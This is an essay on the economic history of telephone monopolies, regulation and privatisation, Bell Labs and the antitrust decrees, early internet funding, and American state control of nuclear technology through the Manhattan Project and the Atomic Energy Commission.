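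The benefit of connecting telephone subscribers is a weak argument for common ownership, because separate companies can provide the same benefit by carrying each other's calls. Wisconsin prohibited duplicate lines and required companies to connect with each other, and it still had about a thousand independent operators in 1919. That year, its chief regulator told Congress that costs were low.

Vail could also have argued that telephone service was a natural monopoly. Janson and Yoo doubt that it was, because the cost per telephone rose as a system grew. An operator could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive cables between them. Federal figures for 1916 show higher running costs per telephone at larger companies. But large companies served large cities, where each subscriber could call far more people, so the figures don't show whether two companies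 in the same city would have cost more than one, which is the test of a natural monopoly. Two companies might well have cost more, even if city telephones were always expensive, because they would have put two sets of poles and wires along the same streets.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

Independents complained that Vail's purchases broke the antitrust laws, which forbid companies to monopolise a trade. AT&T settled with the Justice Department in December 1913. In a letter from its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, the company promised to sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying direct competitors, and let independents use its long-distance lines.

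The Kingsbury Commitment let AT&T keep what it had already bought and go on buying companies that were not direct competitors. It did not make rivals in the same town carry each other's calls. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* explains that the long-distance offer covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, added ten cents to each call, and required the whole call to travel over Bell wires. In 1900, by AT&T's own count, at least 95 per cent of calls went less than 50 miles. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), a commentary that draws lessons for AI, describes the American bargain as a monopoly granted in exchange for duties of open access, though in 1913 those duties were still very limited.

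Janson and Yoo dispute the common view among historians that the Commitment was ineffective. Figures in History of Computer Communications on the number of telephones Bell bought and sold support them for the first three years.

| Year | Telephones bought | Telephones sold | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 135,924 | 42,645 | 93,279 |
| 1913 | 19,187 | 16,617 | 2,570 |
| 1914 | 23,327 | 1,729 | 21,598 |
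| 1915 | 34,428 | 15,188 | 19,240 |
| 1916 | 31,290 | 15,849 | 15,441 |
| 1917 | 131,853 | 10,333 | 121,520 |
| 1918 | 104,497 | 111,757 | −7,260 |

By then, many independents had finished building in the areas Bell had ignored, and faced expensive direct competition if they wanted to grow further. They proposed letting Bell buy competing telephones if it gave up an equal number elsewhere, and the Justice Department accepted. These swaps left Bell's total unchanged but could leave each town with one supplier.

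### A year under the Post Office

On 31 July 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took control of the telephone and telegraph companies. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted public ownership for years. Congress approved the takeover as an emergency measure, mainly because it feared a telegraph strike and enemy spying.

Burleson had nobody who could run a telephone network, so he told the companies' managers to keep running theirs. His contract with AT&T maintained the company's dividend of $8 a share and covered any losses. Shareholders still owned the company, and its executives soon filled the board that ran the system, but taxpayers bore the risk. The contract closely resembled the guarantee that had protected British investors in Indian railways.

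Burleson raised prices, although the public had expected a service that did not seek a profit to charge less. He introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, which he cut to $3.50 after the armistice. In January 1919 he raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent, with large discounts at night to move calls away from the busy hours, and he then approved higher local rates. Janson and Yoo put the increases at roughly $50 million. State commissions won injunctions against some of the increases, but the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions in June. Even with the higher rates, the government owed AT&T $13 million for its losses, of which the company waived $4 million.

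Kingsbury told Congress that AT&T's payroll had risen from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and that the price of copper had doubled by 1917. He thought the company would have sought higher rates anyway. The year of government control is therefore weak evidence of how a permanent state service would have performed. But it was politically decisive, because consumers disliked the rates, telephone operators in New England had gone on strike, and state regulators resented losing their powers. The companies got their property back on 31 July 1919 and could keep the new rates for up to four months while they applied to the states. The war also helped AT&T's reputation, according to John and Laborie, who point to its work for the Army's Signal Corps.

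Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson did more than is usually recognised to restore Bell's monopoly, by ordering competing systems to consolidate and approving 34 such mergers. But the table shows that Bell's big net gain came in 1917, before he took over, and that in 1918 it sold slightly more telephones than it bought. His policy may have ended competition in particular towns, but it did not enlarge Bell that year. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 probably mattered more. It exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws if regulators approved them, and by 1934 the federal regulator had approved 271 of 274. Bell then had about 80 per cent of the country's telephones, and it remained a regulated private monopoly until an antitrust case broke it up in 1984.

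### The European ministry

Most European governments put the telephone under a ministry of posts, telegraphs and telephones, usually known as a PTT. The minister set the charges, civil servants ran the exchanges, and the ministry decided whether anyone else could offer a service. Many governments had first let private companies try out the invention at their own risk, then bought them out once it worked.

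In Britain, the Post Office's telegraph monopoly was extended to the telephone in 1880, when a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph. The Post Office, which had a loss-making telegraph to protect, licensed private companies and took a share of their revenue. In 1892 it announced that it would buy the long-distance lines of the largest, the National Telephone Company, and confine the company to local service (*A History of the British Post Office (BPO)*). The company's licence was due to end in 1911, so it had the same reason to hold back investment as a French railway near the end of its concession. The Post Office took over the company's system in 1912. The main exception was Hull, where the council kept its own telephone service.

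A telephone network needs new capital for as long as it is growing. Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that each additional telephone required about $150 of investment and that AT&T had installed 168,000 in three months, which implies an investment of about $25 million. AT&T could sell shares and bonds, although it was then paying nearly 7 per cent for capital. A PTT had to ask the finance ministry for money, and the ministry counted a loan for telephone cables as government borrowing even if subscribers' payments would more than repay it.

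Suppose 100,000 people a year want a telephone at the official price, and the finance ministry allows enough capital to connect 80,000. The waiting list grows by 20,000 a year, so after five years it has 100,000 names and a new applicant waits 15 months. A private monopoly would probably raise its price or borrow more. The PTT often could do neither, because ministers did not want to annoy existing subscribers with higher prices and the finance ministry had other uses for the money.

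France had this problem almost from the start. The state took over the main private company in 1889 and relied on loans from towns and local businesses to build new exchanges. In the early 1970s, applicants commonly waited more than a year for a telephone. Governments then let the service raise far more money outside the ordinary budget, partly through special companies that sold securities to the public and leased equipment to the PTT. The number of lines rose from about 7 million in 1975 to about 20 million in the early 1980s, while the service remained under state ownership.

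In Britain, several hundred thousand applications for a telephone were still waiting around 1950, and many households had to share a line with a neighbour. Equipment shortages also left Bell with a long waiting list just after the Second World War, but the company cleared it within a few years. By the 1970s, Americans and Swedes could normally expect a telephone within days or weeks.

Sweden complicates the argument that state ownership held back the telephone. Its state telegraph agency kept separate accounts from the post office and competed with a private company in Stockholm, which in the 1880s had more telephones for its size than almost any other city. The agency bought its rival in 1918 and had a near-monopoly afterwards.

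| Telephones per 100 people (approximate) | 1914 | Mid-1970s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 70 |
| Sweden | 4 | 66 |
| Britain | Under 2 | 38 |
| France | Under 1 | 26 |

Richer people buy more telephones, so income explains some of the American lead, but it cannot explain the whole table. In 1914 Britain's income per head was within about a fifth of America's, and Sweden was much poorer than Britain but had more than twice as many telephones per head. By the mid-1970s France was slightly richer than Britain and not far behind Sweden. Other differences mattered, such as Britain's fast and cheap post, which made a telephone less useful. The European comparison suggests that access depended more on whether the state let its telephone service invest than on whether the state owned it.

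### What happened when governments sold

Britain separated British Telecom from the Post Office in 1981 and sold just over half of it in 1984, partly so that it could invest without adding to public borrowing. The government licensed one rival and limited rises in BT's main charges to inflation minus 3 percentage points, the first use of the RPI−X system that it later applied to electricity. Dozens of countries sold their telephone companies over the next two decades, which gave economists far more cases to study than the early history offers.

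Ros (2000) found that privatising telephone companies in Latin America reduced unmet demand for telephones by about 28 per cent. Waiting lists also shrink when a company raises its prices, because some applicants drop out. The estimate therefore controls for tariff rebalancing, in which companies typically raise low local charges and cut high long-distance ones.

In *Competition, privatization, and regulation in telecommunications markets in developing countries*, Wallsten tried to separate the effects of privatisation from those of the reforms that often came with it. He followed 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997 and compared each country with itself over time. He measured competition by the number of mobile operators that the old telephone company did not own. When a country had more of these operators, it also had more main lines and payphones per person and cheaper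 local calls. Privatisation was associated with better performance when the country also had an independent regulator. Privatisation alone brought few benefits and was associated with a lower capacity to connect new customers.

Without a rival or a regulator, a private monopoly could still profit by charging more and connecting fewer people. Governments that needed money sometimes made this worse by promising buyers that they would keep competitors out for several years, since investors pay more for a company with a guaranteed monopoly. Wallsten warns that such promises may harm customers.

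Li and Xu (2004), in *The Impact of Privatization and Competition in the Telecommunications Sector*, used a larger panel of countries from 1990 to 2001 and were more favourable to privatisation. Full privatisation, which gave private owners control, substantially increased output, the spread of telephones and productivity. Partial privatisation, which left the state in control, had no significant effect. A theory based on residual control would predict this, since selling a minority of the shares raises money but leaves the same people making the decisions. Competition also increased investment and productivity, and the two reforms worked better together at extending the network and restraining prices.

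The studies disagree about how much a sale achieves by itself, perhaps because they cover different countries and years, and because Li and Xu separate full from partial sales. Governments also chose when to sell, and some may have been opening their economies or recovering from debt crises at the same time. The data on the other reforms are also poor. Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda point out that records of competition often show whether the law allows it rather than whether a rival is operating, and that regulators may say they are independent when they are not.

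The averages can hide cases like Mexico, which sold its telephone company, Telmex, in 1990 to a group led by the businessman Carlos Slim and protected the company's long-distance monopoly until 1996. Faccio and Zingales cite a 2012 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that still found too little competition in Mexican telecommunications. Slim had the world's largest fortune in 2014, at nearly $80 billion. It fell to $47 billion by 2016, partly because new regulations had lowered the share price of his mobile company.

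## Did protected monopoly make Bell Labs possible, and what did opening it up do?

The best defence of the American telephone monopoly is its record of invention, which waiting lists and prices don't measure. Bell Laboratories, the research company that AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary Western Electric set up in 1925, produced the transistor, the solar cell and the mathematical theory of information. Its admirers regard this long-term research as a public good that the country lost when it broke up the monopoly. Critics think much of the value appeared only when the government forced Bell to let others use its inventions. The government opened up the Bell System twice, in 1956 and 1984, and economists have measured what happened to invention each time.

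### How telephone bills paid for research

Each of Bell's local operating companies paid AT&T a small percentage of its revenue, and AT&T spent part of this fee on research. Western Electric paid for the design of particular products and recovered the money through its equipment prices. Rate-of-return regulation counted the fee as an operating cost and the equipment as part of the capital base, so subscribers paid for both. The armed forces also paid for a good deal of work, including wartime radar.

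*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that the Bell System spent 2 to 3 per cent of its turnover on research and development between 1966 and 1982. A customer with bills of $100 a year therefore contributed $2 or $3. Bell had so many customers that its revenue in 1965 was $11 billion. The laboratories had a staff of 15,000 that year, up from 6,000 in 1950, when they already employed about 1 per cent of all American scientists and engineers.

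A company that expects to keep its monopoly can wait years for research to pay off. Suppose research costing $10 million today would save $30 million across the country's telephone networks in 15 years. At 5 per cent interest, that saving is worth $14.4 million now. A company that expects to still run 85 per cent of the telephones then would value its share at about $12.3 million and go ahead. A company that expects to run 20 per cent would value its share at $2.9 million, and would have to sell licences to its competitors to recover the cost.

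Regulation weakened the reward for research, because commissions eventually passed savings on to customers, but it also let Bell recover the cost of research that led nowhere. Cost recovery can't be the whole explanation, because America's electricity companies worked under much the same formula and left most research to manufacturers such as General Electric. Bell was unusual in being a national monopoly that also made its own equipment, so it could use an invention almost anywhere in the system.

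When the laboratories opened, nobody knew which sciences would help telephony, so the laboratories hired from many fields. Some of the most valuable results were mundane. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, plastic insulation for telephone wires was among the inventions that saved AT&T billions. The transistor, which John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley developed from 1947, also met an obvious need. It could replace vacuum tubes, which switched and amplified electric current but were bulky and often burned out.

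Claude Shannon's information theory (1948) was more abstract. Shannon measured information in bits, or choices between two equally likely alternatives, and proved that every channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry them with as few errors as the user likes. For a channel with bandwidth W and ordinary random noise, the limit in bits per second is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N),

where S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second, however clever the equipment at each end. Engineers could now tell how far a design fell short of the best possible one. In 1969 Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing Unix, an operating system (the software that manages a computer's other programs), whose descendants now run most servers and smartphones.

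### Products Bell held back or kept out

In 1934 Clarence Hickman, a Bell Labs engineer, developed an answering machine that recorded messages on magnetised steel tape. AT&T did not patent or sell it. The historian Mark Clark later found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives, along with memoranda explaining the decision. Clark, quoted in Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, concluded that AT&T "actively discouraged" others from using magnetic recording. Executives feared that people would make fewer calls if the other person might be recording them. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* describes the same worry about privacy.

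AT&T delayed Hickman's answering machine by about 20 years. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company suppressed the answering machine for more than half a century, but that is true only for ordinary subscribers, and only if the count starts with a Danish machine of the 1890s. Large firms could use phonograph-based machines on their private telephone systems from the early 1920s, and magnetic machines went on sale in America in 1953.

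AT&T's tariff, the terms of service that regulators approved, prohibited customers from attaching devices that AT&T had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. It had no electrical connection to the line, yet the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had regulated interstate telephone service since 1934, upheld the ban. The manufacturer appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the commission in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956). The judges noted that a subscriber could get the same effect with a cupped hand, and held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

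The Carterfone was a harder case because it carried calls. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, sold it to people who worked far from a telephone and used two-way radios. An operator placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, which passed the sound between the telephone and the radio. AT&T told customers that the device broke its rules. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban and held that customers could attach equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T then required them to rent a protective connecting device from the telephone company. The FCC replaced this requirement in the late 1970s with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

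AT&T was also unreceptive to packet switching, which the internet depends on. A telephone call occupies a circuit throughout, even when nobody is speaking. A packet network cuts messages into small blocks, each with an address, so that many users can share the same lines. Paul Baran developed the idea in the early 1960s at RAND, a research institute working for the US Air Force, which wanted communications that could survive a nuclear attack. By Baran's account, AT&T's engineers insisted it would not work, and the company did not want to help create a competitor.

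The economists Schnitzer and Watzinger add two more "missing inventions". AT&T took seven decades to offer a telephone in any colour but black, and Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed much of the technology. The second example is weak evidence against the company, because Bell submitted a plan for a cellular system in 1971 and the FCC did not license commercial service until the early 1980s.

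These cases are compatible with Bell's enthusiasm for research. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains little from an invention that replaces its own product. Suppose an existing service earns $10 million a year, and a new one would earn $14 million but wipe out the old. The monopolist would gain only $4 million a year, while a newcomer that took the whole market would gain $14 million. If development costs the equivalent of $6 million a year, only the newcomer has a reason to proceed, but it can't do so if the monopolist controls the network. The transistor and plastic insulation made Bell's network cheaper to run, whereas the answering machine threatened to reduce calls and packet switching threatened the network's design.

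### Opening the patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. While the case was pending, AT&T was reluctant to draw attention to its power by charging a high price for the transistor. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that AT&T instead let any company buy a licence for an advance of $25,000, which counted towards later royalties. More than 30 did so. In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how to make transistors. Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from the licensees' discoveries.

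Jack Kilby, later a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, took the course. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953 and went on to sell more than 1.5 million of its pocket radios. To measure the wider effect, Nagler and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents, since inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on. After 1952 these citations were about 135 per cent higher than citations to similar patents would predict. They did not rise further when royalties fell to zero in 1956, so access and training seem to have mattered more than price.

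The exact figure deserves little weight because it rests on 72 patents and, as Nagler and colleagues acknowledge, an invention this important has no close equivalent for comparison. Watzinger and colleagues had earlier put the increase at 52 per cent, using a larger group of patents. Neither estimate can show whether the later inventions would have come anyway after a few years' delay.

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The Defense Department had lobbied hard to keep Bell intact, and the attorney general had invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In return for keeping Western Electric, AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalty. These made up 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. The decree also confined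 Bell to telecommunications.

The decree changed who could use Bell's patents but left the company's structure alone, so it is an unusually clean test of the effect of access by itself. Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents held by others that were published in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had the same number of citations up to 1949. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, when the lawsuit began, so that the case could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate. From 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, they cited the Bell patents more.

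Between 1955 and 1960 each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year, compared with an expected 0.115. This 17 per cent increase amounts to roughly 1,000 extra citations if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents. Another draft of the research put the increase at 7 per cent, so it is more certain that citations rose than by how much. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, and those from everyone else by 6 per cent. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which the decree excluded because they already had agreements to share patents with Bell, did not cite Bell's patents any more than before. Growing interest in Bell's fields is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

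In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report that the increase lasted but was confined to markets outside telecommunications. About 42 per cent of the patents were used mainly in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit targeted, where the decree had almost no effect. Manufacturers could now copy Bell's designs for free, but they had hardly anyone to sell to because Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In other industries Bell had patents but no products, and the decree prevented it from introducing any.

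### Opening the network

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, and this time it insisted on changing the company's structure. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local operating companies on 1 January 1984. They became seven regional companies, which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines and could not make equipment themselves. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The local companies soon began buying more equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

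Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in fields where Bell had been active with patenting in neighbouring fields where it had not. They used the narrow groups into which patent offices sort inventions, and counted a group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. This gave 232 telecommunications groups and 6,144 comparison groups from the same broader classes. Patenting in the two sets moved together from 1970 until the breakup was announced, then diverged.

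| Patents filed per year, 1982–90 | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All US inventors, in Bell's fields | +19% | +7% to +31% |
| The same, leaving out Bell and its successors | +21% | +8% to +34% |
| Bell and its successors | −107 (−24%) | −148 to −67 |
| Bell and its successors, most-cited tenth only | +16 (+37%) | +13 to +19 |

The overall increase was about 1,065 patents a year. Some 63 per cent of it came from organisations that had patented before, which suggests that many capable firms had been waiting for a chance to enter. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. The number of technical subgroups with at least one new patent rose by 7 per cent relative to the comparison fields.

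Schnitzer and Watzinger have summarised the result for Bell as a fall in total patents with no fall in important ones. The estimate for important patents is actually an increase, but both Bell figures are less reliable than the 19 per cent. Both come from comparing Bell with a weighted average of other companies whose earlier patenting followed a similar path. IBM makes up 49 per cent of the average used for total patents, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If IBM patented more as a result, the comparison overstates Bell's decline.

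The 19 per cent figure may also be too high. If engineers moved into telecommunications from neighbouring fields, those fields lost inventions that the comparison counts as a gain for telecommunications. Other changes in the early 1980s, such as software patents and new rules for data services, explain only part of the increase, which is still 16 per cent when software and data patents are excluded.

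### What patents can't show

Patents are "a noisy measure" of innovation, as Watzinger and Schnitzer put it. A patent shows that an invention was new, but not that anyone used it or made money from it. In 1934 a federal investigation found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used 4,225 of them. Companies facing new competitors may also patent ideas they would once have left unprotected. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore checked research spending, which rose at other telecommunications companies from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales around the time of the break-up. This suggests that more patenting of the same ideas does not explain the whole increase in patents.

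A bigger problem is that patent counts leave out some of the work people admire Bell Labs for. Shannon's theory was mathematics, which can't be patented, and Unix was software, which was hard to patent in 1969. Because the 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, it licensed Unix cheaply to universities, where students learned from it and improved it. Few of those benefits appear in the citation figures, so the figures probably understate what the decree achieved. Counting only the most-cited tenth of patents doesn't do much to isolate rare breakthroughs either, since Bell averaged about 42 patents a year in that group before the break-up and almost none was as important as the transistor.

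Defenders of the old monopoly can therefore accept every number in the table and still argue that the country lost something. The evidence from the first few years is against them. AT&T's research budget grew from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, with roughly a tenth for basic science, and work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes. But the laboratory's scientists and working habits dated from the monopoly, and these can sustain a laboratory for years. AT&T put most of Bell Labs into a separate company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent's sales collapsed after 2000, and in 2008 its successor stopped most basic physics research.

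This decline fits the argument for patient monopoly, but the delay makes the cause hard to establish. The telecommunications industry crashed in 2001, and large American companies that had never been broken up also cut back their basic research. The argument is strongest as an explanation of how the transistor and information theory came to exist. The decrees can't refute it, because they opened up inventions that telephone customers had already paid for. The 1956 decree was also a poor test of whether free access discourages research, since it ended royalties only on patents Bell already had.

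### Who paid for the early internet?

The early internet shows that long-term research in communications did not require a monopoly's profits. In 1969 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) connected computers at four research sites in a packet-switched network, the ARPANET. A private contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the switching computers, and universities and other contractors developed much of the software. ARPA did not need the network to make money. In the early 1970s it offered to hand the network to AT&T, which studied the proposal and declined.

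ARPA then paid for the protocols, the common rules that let different networks exchange data, and anyone could use them without a licence. It also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build them into a version of Unix, so software from Bell Labs helped spread a network design that AT&T had turned down. From 1987 the National Science Foundation spent about $58 million on a faster national network linking universities. MCI, a long-distance company that had fought AT&T for the right to connect to its local lines, supplied the circuits.

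State ownership of telephones was no substitute for this kind of funding. Donald Davies, who independently invented packet switching at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, proposed a national network in 1965 but could not persuade the Post Office to build one. In France, a government research institute funded an experimental network, Cyclades, whose design influenced the internet's. The telephone ministry preferred a system that gave it more control over the traffic, and the government ended support for Cyclades in the late 1970s. All three telephone monopolies, one private and two public, had the same reason to resist packet switching: they had invested heavily in circuit switching.

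The case for compulsory access fits this history better, although ARPA's protocols were open from the start and no court had to release them. People outside the universities still needed a way onto the telephone network. The Carterfone ruling and the standards that followed let them plug in modems, which turn data into sounds that a telephone line can carry. When the National Science Foundation shut down its network in April 1995, commercial networks took over the traffic. Most households reached them by dialling up over local lines that the Bell System's customers had paid for.

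## What happened when governments owned nuclear technology outright?

Before it paid contractors to build the ARPANET, the United States government had used contractors on a much larger scale to develop nuclear technology. Universities and charitable foundations had supported much of the early research in nuclear physics. Between 1942 and 1945, the United States Army turned that research into an industry in which the government owned the main plants and companies ran them.

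### An army project run by companies

In September 1942 the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in charge of the project to build an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants that December, and the United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima 31 months later.

A bomb needed either plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, or uranium-235, which accounts for only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nobody had made either in quantity. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), Groves built full-scale plants for three methods before any one had been proven, and skipped most of the pilot plants that would normally come first. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, broke down so badly in December 1943 that he shut its first unit and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. Work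 on the gaseous diffusion plant nearby began before anyone could make the porous barrier it depended on.

Those two plants, which both separated uranium-235, together cost $990 million, more than half of the $1.89 billion that Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* counts up to the end of 1945. Gosling gives a total of about $2.2 billion. Either figure is around 1 per cent of America's GDP in 1945, roughly the share of British GDP that private investors had put into the London and Birmingham Railway. So the size of the bill doesn't explain why the state had to pay it. The railway's promoters could estimate demand by counting coach passengers, whereas the bomb might not work and the government was its only possible customer.

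The Army owned the plants but had nobody of its own to run them. DuPont, a chemical company, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant, a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

OSTI's official history *DuPont Company* explains that DuPont refused to make a profit on the plutonium project because its review had found poor odds of regular production in 1945, and because its profits from explosives in the First World War had earned it the label "merchants of death". The government repaid DuPont's costs, added a fee of one dollar, kept all the patents and covered any losses or liabilities. In return, DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and the Chicago scientists who had invented the process had to accept a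 subordinate role.

A contractor on these terms gains nothing by cutting costs. The terms suited a buyer who cared mainly about speed, but that is little evidence of how they would work when money was tight. The fee also gave DuPont no reason to stay. The company left Hanford in 1946, despite a plea from the secretary of war, and General Electric took over. The state's power to replace a contractor is of little use unless another one wants the job. A history from Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, records that the neighbouring Clinton Laboratory had no contractor from January 1947 to February 1948.

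### What Congress knew

The War Department took the money from budgets for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production". Patterson (1945), the under-secretary of war, wrote in a memorandum that officials had described the project to a House subcommittee only "in a general way", in secret sessions. He added that members had heard a good deal about it from their constituents, as might be expected with about 120,000 people working on it.

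In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb without most members knowing it, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The few leaders who knew helped hide the money in appropriations bills. Harry Truman, then a senator, asked about the unexplained spending, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop his inquiry (National Constitution Center, *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*). Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president.

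Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise, because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. But the government also used its war powers to take the land of roughly 1,500 people around Hanford. The secrecy continued after the war, and Aftergood (2014), who studies government secrecy, describes the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programmes, with hidden budgets and as little notice to Congress as possible. Despite the secrecy, the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations.

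### A state monopoly opens to companies

After the war many of the scientists campaigned against leaving atomic energy to the Army. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), five civilians who took over in January 1947. The government owned all fissile material, the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the facilities for producing it. Information about weapons and fissile material was secret from the moment it was created and stayed secret unless the commission released it. Private companies could run the plants under contract but could not own a reactor or sell its power. A new joint committee of Congress was mainly responsible for oversight, and its members were among the technology's strongest enthusiasts.

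Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute this more to the Cold War than to a shortage of energy. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build useful power stations first, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Companies had complained that they could not plan without access to secret data. The new Act opened much of the data and allowed companies to own reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

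The AEC then offered research in its laboratories, fixed subsidies and seven years' free use of fuel. By August 1955 five companies or consortiums had announced plans for nuclear plants. This pleased the commission but not the Democrats on the joint committee, who proposed in 1956 that the government build six pilot plants itself. Their bill failed narrowly. The commission's policy depended on private construction, and from then on it badly needed private reactors to show that the policy was working.

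### Capping the bill for an accident

Insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other American industry but far less than a serious accident might cost. In March 1957 a study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a power station near Chicago unless the government did something about liability.

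The Price-Anderson Act, passed that August, added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of private insurance and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Victims of the $7 billion accident would have been guaranteed 8 per cent of their losses, though Congress could vote more. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. He did not base it on any estimate of risk, and Walker and Wellock describe the choice as rather arbitrary.

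Even without the Act, limited liability would have protected a utility's shareholders. The company would have gone bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster, and the victims might have received very little. The Act's cap on liability mattered most to companies with a great deal to lose, above all suppliers such as General Electric, which could have faced claims for reactors run by others. The cap probably did bring private firms in, but it also weakened reactor owners' financial reason to prevent the worst harm, because they would not have to pay for it.

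Congress has since moved most of the burden to the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceeded that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors would pay up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion. Private insurance covered all of the largest payout so far, about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, have exceeded $90 billion, while the limit for a comparable American accident would be $47.8 billion.

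### The promoter that was also the regulator

The 1954 Act required the AEC to make weapons, encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from it. The conflict between these duties became clear within two years, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit. The commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

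While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and would let the joint committee have it only in confidence. It then approved construction by three to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before the reactor could operate. One of the majority admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". In 1966, after the reactor had begun operating, a loose metal plate blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

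Senator Anderson responded by attaching conditions to his liability bill. They made the expert panel permanent, made its reports on licences public, and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the conditions but wanted the liability cap too much to fight them.

The large reactors of the late 1960s raised a more serious problem. If a pipe broke and the cooling water drained away, the core could melt through the containment building, so public safety depended on an emergency system that pumped in more water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the original break. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of predicting an accident were unreliable, but they did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches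 in a power reactor.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the joint committee. It was under pressure to issue licences faster, and from 1965 to 1970 its regulatory staff had grown by about 50 per cent while their caseload grew by about 600 per cent. It also feared for the breeder programme, to which it had been diverting money from this kind of safety research. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC acted hastily to protect public confidence when it should have taken time to study the problem.

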